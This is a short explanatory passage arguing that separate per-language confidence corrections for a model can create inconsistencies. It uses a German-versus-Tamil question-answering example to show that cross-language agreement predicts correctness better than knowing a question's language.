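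Separate confidence corrections can create new inconsistencies. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 factual questions correctly in German and 60 in Tamil, and all 60 are among the 90. A correction for Tamil would lower its confidence to 60% on every Tamil question, including those it answers identically in German. When the two answers agree, they are right at least 86% of the time, and when they differ, the Tamil one is always wrong. For questions whose answer doesn't depend on the country, a developer would therefore learn more about whether a Tamil answer is right by asking again in German than by knowing that the question was in Tamil.
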